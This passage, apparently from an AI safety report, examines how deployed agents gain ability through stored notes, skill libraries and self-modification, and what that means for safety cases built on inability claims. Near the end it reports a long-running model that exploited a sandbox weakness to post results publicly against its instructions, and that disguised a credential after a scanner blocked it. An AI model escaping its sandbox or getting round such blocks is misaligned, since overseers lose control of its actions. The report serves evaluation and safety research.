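A uniform prior gives even odds that the model succeeds more than half the time, which is implausible for a weak model attempting a hard attack. Testers usually know more than a uniform prior assumes, and they can use that knowledge. In the invented ten-step attack, they could measure the success rate of each step with a few hundred trials and multiply the ten rates. This gives an estimate of 0.1% for the whole attack without thousands of full attempts, but it assumes that the steps are independent.

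Every calculation so far also assumes that p stays the same. The textbook statement of the rule in O'Reilly's *Case Summary* requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability.

### When the success rate grows

If p changes from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Suppose people make 100 attempts a day for 180 days and p starts at one in a million. The table gives the chance of at least one success for several rates of growth in p. All the figures are illustrative.

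| p doubles every | p on day 180 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1 in a million | 1.8% |
| 90 days | 4 in a million | 3.8% |
| 60 days | 8 in a million | 5.8% |
| 30 days | 64 in a million | 24% |
| 15 days | about 4,100 in a million | 99.98% |

In the ten-step attack, each reliable script doubles the success rate, so a doubling every 30 days takes only one useful script a month. Even on day 180, an agent improving at this rate would fail 99.99% of the time, and a tester who ran a thousand trials would probably see no successes.

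Growth also makes the end of the window much riskier than the beginning. With a doubling every 30 days, the chance of a success in the first 90 days is 3%, so halving the window cuts the risk by a factor of eight.

More testing before release doesn't show which row of the table applies. Suppose the testers run three million trials in December without a success, which bounds p at about one in a million. Every row starts from the same p, so this result is equally likely whatever the growth rate. Thirty million trials would tighten the bound on the starting p but still leave the growth rate unknown. Testing can help if the testers already have grounds for linking the starting p to the growth rate, for example because similar models that started weaker also improved more slowly, but those grounds come from observing how other systems changed.

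To estimate growth, testers have to measure the agent with at least two stored states, such as an empty notes file and one with three months of entries. Successes that happen once in a million attempts are too rare to compare this way, so testers have to use easier tasks, as in the controlled experiments that measure how much agents gain from what they store.

### Reusing evidence from before the change

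Other engineers have had to justify long periods of operation from short tests. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses an aircraft type that might make 100 million to a billion flights but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. It suggests requiring confidence only for, say, the first six months and the few aircraft that will be flying by then. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead.

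This reasoning has a gap when the agent keeps learning. Six months of safe flying are informative about the next six because the software is the same, but a learning agent's past record comes from a time when it had fewer scripts. If p doubles every 30 days, an agent with a 97% chance of getting through its first 90 days without a successful attack has a 21% chance of at least one in the next 90.

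Statisticians can carry evidence over to a changed system, but they need an extra premise to do so. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) writes this premise as Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, where X_A and X_B are the failure probabilities before and after the change and φ is the assessor's confidence that the failure probability has not risen. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that even a fairly high φ may not help much. In one case, an assessor has 69 million fatality-free miles from version A of a car and is 80% confident that version B is safer, but version B must still be driven a great many miles itself.

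For the payroll agent, the premise is that it is no better at attacking the network in June than it was in December. A company that gave the agent a skill library to improve its software work can't claim much confidence in this without testing. If φ is low, the December trials provide little evidence about the agent in June.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate small probabilities with less testing when the model stays fixed. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in a million samples. The paper calls the chance that a particular query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it directly when the bad behaviour is a specific piece of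 text. They can therefore assign a probability even to a query that has never produced the behaviour.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the method forecasts how high those go as the number of queries rises. It has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
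2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line at the top end of many distributions.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller fractions that matter in a large deployment.

Suppose, for illustration, that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if the straight-line trend holds, it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The highest probability should then be 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, among 10,000 queries and about one in 2,400 among 100,000.

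Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output across a whole deployment, using the same product formula as for a growing p. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That is impressive for an event that never occurred in the test, but a safety case with a 1% limit would need a forecast well below 1% to allow for an error of that size.

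The method extrapolates from few queries to many without accounting for when they are made, so a million queries on the first day count the same as a million spread over six months. Each elicitation probability is defined for one model with one distribution of outputs, and the test queries have to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can help match the query distributions but doesn't handle shifts over time. They checked the method only on deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test.

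Testers might extend this method to an agent that learns through text by treating the notes file as part of the query. They could generate a thousand notes files from simulated months of work, measure how likely the agent is to succeed with each, and forecast that likelihood for the worst file among 100,000. This would help with a large fleet at one point in time, but if the simulated work covers only two months, it wouldn't show what the files will be like in month six. Jones and colleagues also suggest recalculating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. This suits a changing agent better because each new forecast would start from the agent's current state.

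### A theorem about agents that change themselves

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a result about *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learnability* for learners that can change their own design. A family of predictors is PAC learnable if a learner given enough examples can, with high probability, come close to the best predictor in the family. The number of examples needed may depend on the required accuracy and confidence, but the same number must work for every possible distribution of data.

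Whether such a number exists depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. If a family can match any labels on a million examples, a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence that the predictor will work on the next one.

An ordinary learner chooses from one fixed family, while a self-modifying learner can also move to a larger one. Wang and colleagues consider the union of all the families such a learner could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes, and prove that this union is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If it is, a standard bound covers the whole union at once. Otherwise, for any number of examples, there is some distribution on which the learner fails. Their simplest example is a learner that separates two classes with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree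 whenever this improves its score on the data. The guarantee holds if the degree has a maximum, but without one it is lost, even though each step can look like an improvement.

They also give a rule that keeps a learner within the limit. The learner accepts a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by a set margin and the new family stays inside a collection fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some amount τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, there can be at most ten changes. The rule works only if the learner can't rewrite it.

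The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the validation data is independent of the training data. The learner changes one kind of component at a time, and only when it can formally prove that the change immediately increases its own measure of success. A working agent violates nearly all of these assumptions. Its actions affect what it sees next, and it may edit its notes, tools and procedures at the same time. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their results outside these conditions as baseline guarantees, not direct guarantees for deployment.

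The theorem is less useful for an inability claim than its title might suggest. When the guarantee fails, good results on known examples no longer ensure good results on new ones, so the agent becomes unreliable but not necessarily dangerous. An agent that keeps the guarantee might learn to attack networks extremely well, and the rule with two conditions is designed to make the agent better at whatever it is learning.

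For an agent with fixed weights and limited notes, the theorem's condition of finite VC dimension holds almost automatically. If the payroll agent's notes are limited to 20,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100,000 possible files. With everything else fixed and no randomness in the output, each file gives one predictor. The VC dimension of a finite family can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its size, so here it is at most about 332,000. But the standard bound requires roughly 33 million examples, ignoring constants, to come within ten percentage points of the best file.

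One step in the proof does carry over. Wang and colleagues stress that a limit on each reachable family doesn't imply a limit on their union. For the same reason, reviewing a skill library one script at a time doesn't establish a limit on the whole library.

### Small differences and separate end states

Tests on the starting state can't supply the growth rate. The natural alternative, which Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, is to run the agent through simulated months of work and observe it. They name two obstacles to this from the mathematics of changing systems.

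Sensitivity to small differences can make an agent's later behavior hard to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two nearly identical starting points move apart exponentially, so even much better measurement extends the forecast only a little. If a difference doubles every week, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten weeks of useful forecast. An agent might behave like this if an early choice about what to write down affects which notes it later retrieves, and those notes affect how it does the next task and what it writes down then. Systems with random steps can also amplify small differences, so randomness in the agent's outputs doesn't remove the problem.

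The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends not to leave. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and moves towards whichever is closest to its starting point. We learn nothing about the other patterns from a run that ends at one of them. In an agent with a memory, stored content influences what the agent retrieves, so a habit can reinforce itself. One copy of the payroll agent might settle into asking engineers for help with network problems, while another builds its own diagnostic tools.

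Sensitivity mostly prevents predictions about individual copies, such as whether one customer's agent will cross the threshold in May. Testers may still be able to estimate the share of copies that cross, much as climate scientists can estimate how many hot days a decade will have without knowing their dates. Unseen attractors make that estimate unreliable too. If 50 simulated histories all end harmlessly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share that could end otherwise, or 60 copies in a fleet of a thousand. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless histories. Neither bound applies when an attacker deliberately steers an agent, because the resulting history isn't drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

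Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one pair of diverging runs can demonstrate sensitivity, and one run can reveal a new attractor, but no set of runs can rule out either. They think it is plausible that today's agents have these problems, though they don't claim this is so, and they suggest designing agents to avoid them. A developer could choose update rules that make different histories converge, or cap an agent's stored experience before forecasts become unreliable. A cap would make a claim that covers a period easier to support, but customers would lose some of what they want from an agent that learns.

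### Certificates that fade with time

If nobody can forecast the change, a developer could trust evidence less as it ages. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a formula for this within a system that would let AI agents trade and sign contracts only at the level their audits support. An audit gives the agent scores for robustness, such as how well it keeps to its constraints under pressure. After a time Δt, the system multiplies each score by e^(−λΔt), where λ is the decay rate. Once a discounted score falls below the minimum for the agent's level, the agent must pass a new audit to keep its permissions.

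This is useful in practice because every certificate above the lowest level eventually expires, even if no one revisits it. But the expiry date depends almost entirely on λ, and Baxi gives neither a value nor a method for estimating one. If an agent scores 0.9 and needs 0.8, its certificate lasts almost six months when λ is 0.02 per month, but only about five weeks when λ is 0.1.

The shape of the curve is also questionable. Baxi describes the decay as slow at first and then accelerating, but exponential decay is fastest at the start. With λ at 0.1, the score of 0.9 loses 0.086 in the first month and 0.029 in the twelfth. Exponential decay suits a certificate that a single random event, such as a leaked password, could invalidate, when the event is equally likely in any month. Skills that build on each other produce the accelerating decay Baxi describes. When p doubles every 30 days, the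 chance that no attack has succeeded is still 97% after 90 days, then falls to 76% by day 180.

The formula can't be applied directly to an inability claim either. Reducing a robustness score with age is cautious because a high score is good. On a dangerous task a high score is bad, so the same multiplication would make an old system look less capable than it was on the day of the test. A developer could discount the margin of safety instead, but a margin that shrinks by a constant fraction never reaches zero, even though a growing ability can cross the threshold. The proposal also ties each certificate to a fingerprint of the agent's architecture and weights, so a new version needs a new audit, but adding sixty scripts to the payroll agent's library would not change that fingerprint.

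Baxi adds random spot checks, which become more likely the longer an agent has gone without an audit. They are meant to catch rapid deterioration and stop agents from preparing for a known date, but they could also supply the missing evidence for λ. Each check would record a certificate's age and how much the score had changed since the certificate was issued. Several hundred checks would show how fast scores change and whether an exponential fits. The auditors would have to test the deployed copies with their notes and scripts attached, and record how much work each copy had done, since an agent that has sat idle for three months has learned nothing in that time.

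## Controlled experiments on how much ability agents gain after release

A period claim needs an estimate of how fast an agent's ability grows, and tests of the agent at release can't provide that estimate. Researchers have begun to compare agents that keep what they store with identical agents that don't. Most of these experiments date from 2026 and use harmless work such as database queries, web browsing and code repair. Agents usually gain some ability when later tasks resemble earlier ones. When tasks arrive in random order, some agents perform worse than if they had stored nothing.

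### Stateful runs and reset runs

In a stateful run, the agent keeps its notes, skills and other stored state from one task to the next. In a reset run, the same agent gets the same tasks, but the experimenters wipe that state before each one. Both runs use the same weights, tools and budget, so any systematic difference in the scores comes from what the agent has stored.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain on task t as gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(reset), where r is the score. Subtracting the reset score prevents easier later tasks from being mistaken for learning, since an easy task is easy in both runs. It also stops a strong model from looking like a good learner merely because it scores highly from the start.

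In the notation used for the three claims, the gain estimates C(M₀, sₜ, H₀) − C(M₀, s₀, H₀), which is how much the stored state improves an otherwise unchanged system. The estimate is loose because C is the best result anyone could get, while these experiments record what the agent achieved on an ordinary attempt.

Tasks have different scoring scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the headroom, the distance between the reset score and the best possible score. An agent that averages 40 out of 100 when reset and 55 when stateful gains 15 points out of a possible 60, or 25%.

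An agent can be hard to reset fully because it may still have access to past information without a memory system. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents that learn, includes runs in which the agent has no memory system. The model that did best in those runs, Gemini-3.7F, often used a search tool in the agent program to read transcripts of its earlier sessions, and it recovered working rules from them. These searches made up 7.6% of its tool calls, compared with at most 1.6% for any other model. A proper reset of the payroll agent would therefore have to cover its session logs too.

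Gains from extra attempts can also be mistaken for learning. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels that build on one another. It compares agents that get one attempt per level with agents that get feedback and a second attempt after a failure. The second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and agent program. But the agents kept their stored state in both settings, so this gain measures the value of feedback and another attempt. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels. That figure doesn't isolate learning either, because an agent that fails one level can't attempt the levels above it.

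An agent with a memory store also reads more text on each task, which might by itself improve performance. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes matched comparisons that separate the effect of learning from that of a longer context. The cause of an improvement doesn't affect whether a system has crossed the danger threshold, but it matters for forecasting gains, because the context window limits how much a longer prompt can help, while a skill library can keep growing.

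*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) looks more closely at where a gain arises. It measures how stored state affects an agent's starting point, exploration and final result in a series of machine-learning research tasks with a fixed budget. If stored state only helps the agent get started faster, the final result may be the same on an easy task, but on a long task with a time limit the head start could decide whether the agent succeeds.

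### Probing one skill repeatedly

Suppose two agents with fixed weights can each pass 40% of a set of proxy tasks after six months of work. The first improved steadily from 10%. The second reached 55% in the third month, before bad notes lowered its score. If the danger threshold is 50%, only the second agent crossed it. A period claim covers every moment in the window, so the highest score matters more than the final one.

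Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, propose measurements that would reveal the difference. As the agent's memory grows, they test it on held-out tasks that never enter that memory. The resulting curve, H(τ), is the share of held-out tasks that the agent gets right with the memory it has after τ pieces of work.

They also retest old tasks with newer memories. Backward transfer is the average change in the score on a task from the agent's first attempt to some later point. Forgetting is the gap between the agent's best score on the task in that period and its score at the end. If an agent fails a task, later learns to do it and then loses the skill, its backward transfer on that task is zero, but its forgetting is as high as it can be. Dong and colleagues found that many memory designs with strong final or average scores also forgot a lot or lowered scores on earlier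 tasks. Although forgetting is a fault for a customer, in a safety case it is evidence that the agent had the ability for a while.

A developer who probes an agent repeatedly and relies on the highest score will tend to overstate the agent's ability. For example, if the agent's true success rate stays at 40% and each monthly probe uses 50 fresh tasks, individual scores will vary by about 7 points either way, and the highest of six will average about 49%. This overstatement errs on the side of caution, and using more tasks in each probe reduces it.

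### Gains with fixed weights

Voyager (2023), an early example of an agent that accumulated skills without any change to its weights, played Minecraft and saved working programs in a skill library. *Continual Learning Bench* is a much stricter test of whether such a store helps. It covers six kinds of work: adapting to a codebase, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, predicting sales and playing poker. Each contains a pattern that the model can't know from its training but can work out from experience.

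In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries that it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

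Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory design, with five runs per task. All 12 gained on average, by 6.2% to 25.4% of their headroom. They report 95% confidence intervals for 11 of the 12, and all 11 exclude zero. The table shows the two models they tested with several memory designs. In the last column, 0% is the score of GPT-5.4 with no stored state and 100% is the best possible score.

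| Model | Memory design | Gain, as share of headroom | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history kept in context | 25.4% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant) | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history kept in context | 20.1% | 20.1% |
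| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE (updates a playbook after each task) | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much with one memory design as with another, though its weights were the same. A test of a model with one kind of memory is therefore weak evidence about the same model with a different kind. More elaborate designs didn't do better. ACE cost about three times as much per run as keeping the full history and produced less than half the gain.

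An agent's gain can also be a poor guide to its level of ability. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2% of its headroom but finished only slightly above a GPT-5.4 agent that started every task afresh. An inability claim is about the level, so a developer can't accept or reject one based only on how fast the system learns.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The best system clearly learned to predict sales and map radio transmitters, but it learned almost nothing about disease outbreaks, the codebase or poker. On the database task, the stateful agent did better mainly because its score rarely dropped to zero, while the reset agent's often did. Saved scripts have a similar effect in the ten-step attack.

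Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these gains for a safety case. Asawa and colleagues chose tasks that reward learning, so ordinary work may produce smaller gains. But each series contains only tens of problems, far fewer than an agent meets in six months, so a deployed agent may gain more. The payroll agent's position is also much like the database agent's, because it works every day on the network it would be attacking.

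*SCLATE* also found that, on the MetaClaw benchmark, every model scored higher with each memory set-up than with the same agent program and no memory. Adding a separate memory system to the agent program's built-in memory improved scores less reliably, and lowered them in 11 of 50 combinations. Scores also depended on the agent program. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 59.8% with Hermes's built-in memory and 46.0% with Claude Code's. *SCLATE* attributes the difference to Hermes's tools for managing skills and to a rule that makes the agent check its work after using a tool.

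### Losses, null results and task order

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory designs with GPT-5-mini on three web-browsing benchmarks. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from both successes and failures. The study ran each setting three times, whereas earlier studies usually reported a single run.

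On WebArena, a set of 812 browsing tasks, the agent without memory completed 54.8%. ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it by 0.7 points. The 1.5-point gain has a p-value of 0.23, so a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the memory had no effect. But with only three runs per setting, a real gain of a few points is still possible.

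The order of the tasks mattered more than the memory design. WebArena's default order puts many easy tasks first, so the agent can learn from them before it reaches harder ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. In one of the two shuffled orders, Agent Workflow Memory lowered the success rate to 49.1%. Shuffling did not make every result worse, and ReasoningBank was less sensitive to task order on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that includes images.

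Part of the trouble was that the agents recorded advice that sounded sensible but didn't fit the test, such as using a programming interface when they could only use a browser, or asking the user for confirmation when there was no user. Ye and colleagues then gave the memory-writing step more information, including the scoring criteria and error messages. This raised ReasoningBank's result in the worse of its shuffled orders from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the agent with no memory.

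One of the notes shows how a habit can reinforce itself. The map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance between two places with a geometric formula instead of using the site's route planner. The estimate was occasionally right, and the agent saved the formula to its memory. This happened only in some runs, but the earlier the agent saved the formula, the more often it retrieved and used it later.

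Such accidents help explain why results varied more between runs when agents had memory, as they did in 17 of 24 comparisons. On the map tasks, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation from 1.3 to 3.9 points, though estimates from three runs are rough.

Greater variation between agents can put some of a fleet over a danger threshold even if the average score falls. Suppose that memory lowers the average score by 2 points and raises the standard deviation from 1.3 to 3.9, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that the extra spread reflects real differences in ability. If the danger threshold is 5 points above the original average, about 36 of a thousand agents with memory would be over it. Without memory, probably none would be. So a developer can't take a lower average as evidence that the whole fleet became less capable.

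Weaker models may gain more from memory, though the evidence is thin and comes from different benchmarks. Earlier studies had reported gains of 3.6 points for Agent Workflow Memory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.2 points for ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini matched or beat those results without memory, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the methods help less when the starting agent is strong. In *Continual Learning Bench*, with the full history in context, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% of its headroom, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained more than Claude Opus 4.7, though their confidence intervals overlap. The pattern deserves follow-up because inability claims are mostly about weaker models.

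Whether memory helps may depend on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task series in coding, research and language reasoning. One is arranged so that later tasks can reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, while the other doesn't guarantee anything reusable. The arranged series clearly separated memory designs that learn well from those that don't. In the unarranged series, the designs often produced limited gains and sometimes losses.

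Testers could give the payroll agent a random selection of past engineering requests to estimate what it learns from ordinary work. They could also give it a series in which each request produces something useful for the ten-step attack, to estimate how far it could get if such a series came up by chance or someone arranged it on purpose.

### Skills that the agent has but doesn't find

An agent may do poorly with memory switched on because its memory contains nothing useful, or because it can't find the useful part. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) offer evidence of the second problem. They ran 27 pairs of code-repair series in random order with Qwen3-Coder-Next. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that drew on one common memory for every task scored 0.008 below an agent that never updated its memory. An agent that filed its skills by type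 of task, and looked up only those for the task at hand, scored 0.055 above the agent that never updated its memory.

Another comparison varied only how the agent looked up skills. The model's weights, the proposed skills, the decisions about which to keep and the completed tasks all stayed the same. Average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816, so the difference came entirely from retrieval. A tester who used only the worse method would have seen much less benefit from the library than it could provide.

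*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the process by which a stored lesson improves an agent's work into four stages. The memory has to preserve the lesson, and the agent has to access it, use it, and get a better outcome from using it. An old note can remain in the store but rank so low in search results that the agent no longer finds it, which the paper calls functional forgetting. The agent could find the note again if someone worded a request differently or updated the search tool.

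Stored state is therefore a problem of elicitation as well as time. Testers who attach the March notes file to a copy of the agent should also try other ways of searching it and point the agent directly at the most relevant scripts. Otherwise, they measure only how well the agent happened to use its library that day.

### When the agent program changes

In all the experiments above, people designed the agent program and the agent changed only what it stored. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, instead tested a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the underlying model stays fixed. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On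 Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Improvements to the agent program alone therefore more than doubled what the same weights could do. This directly challenges the first condition for relying on a snapshot test, that the agent program stays the same. But the figures don't describe ordinary use. The system generated many versions and selected the best by their benchmark scores, and a version chosen this way usually looks somewhat better than it is. Some of the gain was real and more general, since the improved program also helped when the researchers used it with other models.

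A gain from one round of optimisation also doesn't show whether a second would add as much. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, criticise the usual practice of optimising an agent once against a fixed benchmark and reporting the improvement as if it were a stable property of the method. A safety case covering six months needs evidence of what happens over repeated rounds, as tasks change. A single before-and-after comparison shows how much room for improvement there was, but not how quickly a deployed agent would use it.

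### When the weights change

*Continual Learning Bench* leaves out systems that update their weights. The best-known experiment on a model that directs its own weight updates is *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT. The model reads a passage, writes training material about it, and trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that leads to better answers. When tested on questions about the passage without being able to see it, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 47.0% with this method, compared with 33.5% after training directly on the passage.

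The gain was in absorbing facts, and the model is very small by current standards. The model also got worse on passages it had learned earlier as the updates accumulated. Hou and colleagues review studies of older models that found the same pattern in conventional fine-tuning. As those models were trained on one new task after another, their knowledge of particular fields, reasoning and reading comprehension all deteriorated, and their safety behaviour weakened. Larger models forgot more than smaller ones in the range from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

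Such forgetting does not necessarily add safety margin, because the model may still have knowledge it appears to have lost. In one study from the same review, part of the measured forgetting was spurious: the model had stopped applying its knowledge to the old tasks, but researchers could recover it. A developer would therefore need to fine-tune the updated model on the old tasks before concluding that it had lost anything.

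Loss of ability and loss of safety also need separate tests. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that forgetting a skill doesn't necessarily make a system less safe and that a higher benchmark score doesn't show that its safety properties survived. An update could leave a model's scores on everyday work unchanged while making it more willing to help with an attack. That change wouldn't affect the model's inability claim, but it would weaken a safety case that also relied on refusals.

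### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The weights also change when developers release or test a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network attack. The earlier one finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled from three in ten to six in ten, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the model improved. Randomly dividing nine successes between two groups of ten attempts would produce a split at least this uneven 37% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

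Ten attempts were enough to test the inability claim, because both checkpoints succeeded several times. Ten would have been too few only if the model had failed every time, since ten straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% (the exact 95% upper bound, which the rule of three approximates).

The comparison also involves a different source of change from the one the payroll company faces. Anthropic changed the weights through further training before the institute tested the newer checkpoint. Neither result shows how much either model would have improved by keeping notes on its failed attempts. The institute could find out by running each checkpoint once with its notes kept between attempts and once with them wiped.

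### Growth on dangerous tasks

The fixed-weight experiments above are good evidence that stored state can raise scores on database, sales forecasting and browsing tasks. None of them measured its effect on proxy tasks for dangerous abilities, such as simulated attacks or biology tasks, and none comes from a developer's system card.

Most of the wider literature on learning agents is not about how much ability they gain after release. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey 683 papers, covering problems such as poisoned memories and misused permissions, and find little evaluation of agents after they resume learning. Because they focus on whether safety properties survive, their survey can't establish whether anyone has measured growth in a dangerous ability. Gong and colleagues add that studies of sandbox escapes and sabotage don't necessarily show that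 risks accumulate as a system improves itself.

It would be a mistake to fill this gap with a percentage from the harmless tasks, because the benchmark doesn't show which of its six tasks an attack most resembles. If the payroll agent gained 25.4% of its headroom on the ten-step attack, its success rate would rise from 0.1% to about 25%, but if the attack were more like the poker task, the rate would barely change.

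The benchmarks are also too coarse to detect the gain that would make the agent dangerous. The payroll agent has to gain only 0.9% of its headroom to go from a success rate of 0.1% to the danger threshold of 1%, but the narrowest confidence interval in *Continual Learning Bench* extends 2.5 points either way. A study could therefore report no significant gain on the full attack even if the agent had crossed the threshold.

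The change would be much easier to detect by testing individual steps. In the invented example, the agent starts with a 50% success rate on each step, and four reliable scripts raise its average over the ten steps to 70%. Testers would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference with 93 step attempts each in the stateful and reset runs. They would still need a few full attempts to see whether the agent can join the steps together.

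The missing experiment could build on the simulated months of work that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. Testers would add a reset copy for comparison, randomize the order of requests, and test individual steps of the attack, rather than the full attack, at each monthly pause. With 50 simulated histories, six monthly probes in each, and 100 attempts at individual steps per probe, testing the stateful agents would take 30,000 short attempts. That is a large evaluation, but about a tenth of the 298,000 full attempts needed to bound the risk by counting failures.

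## Records of agents in long or live use

The controlled experiments covered harmless work and at most a few hundred tasks. Records of real use cover longer periods and sometimes involve real attacks, but nobody designed them to measure learning. Suppose an agent does something alarming in its third week. It may have gained a new ability, meaning that nobody could have got it to do this on the first day. It may have started doing something it could always have done. Or it may have had more opportunity, such as more hours, more copies or an open network connection. Only a new ability directly contradicts an inability claim, although more opportunity also means more attempts.

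### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model the company built to work unattended for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model did things OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring and later restored limited access.

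In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to block outside access, and submitted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

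OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, which would make it a change in behaviour. It does not report whether an earlier model would have found the weakness if told to keep looking. Even if the new model had an ability that the others lacked, a comparison between different models isn't evidence of growth during use. But the result does show that the time limit is part of elicitation, because an evaluation that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded a failure.

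In another incident, a security scanner recognised a credential and blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised the credential. The blocked attempt gave it information that a fresh copy would not have had, so this may be a small example of ability growing within a session. But a fresh copy might have thought of the disguise without being blocked first.

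OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though extra training helped. This change in behaviour matters most to a safety case that relies on the model obeying a rule given at the start. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with its new safeguards on, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, which is evidence about control. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but nobody can turn that into an upper bound on the risk without the number of runs.

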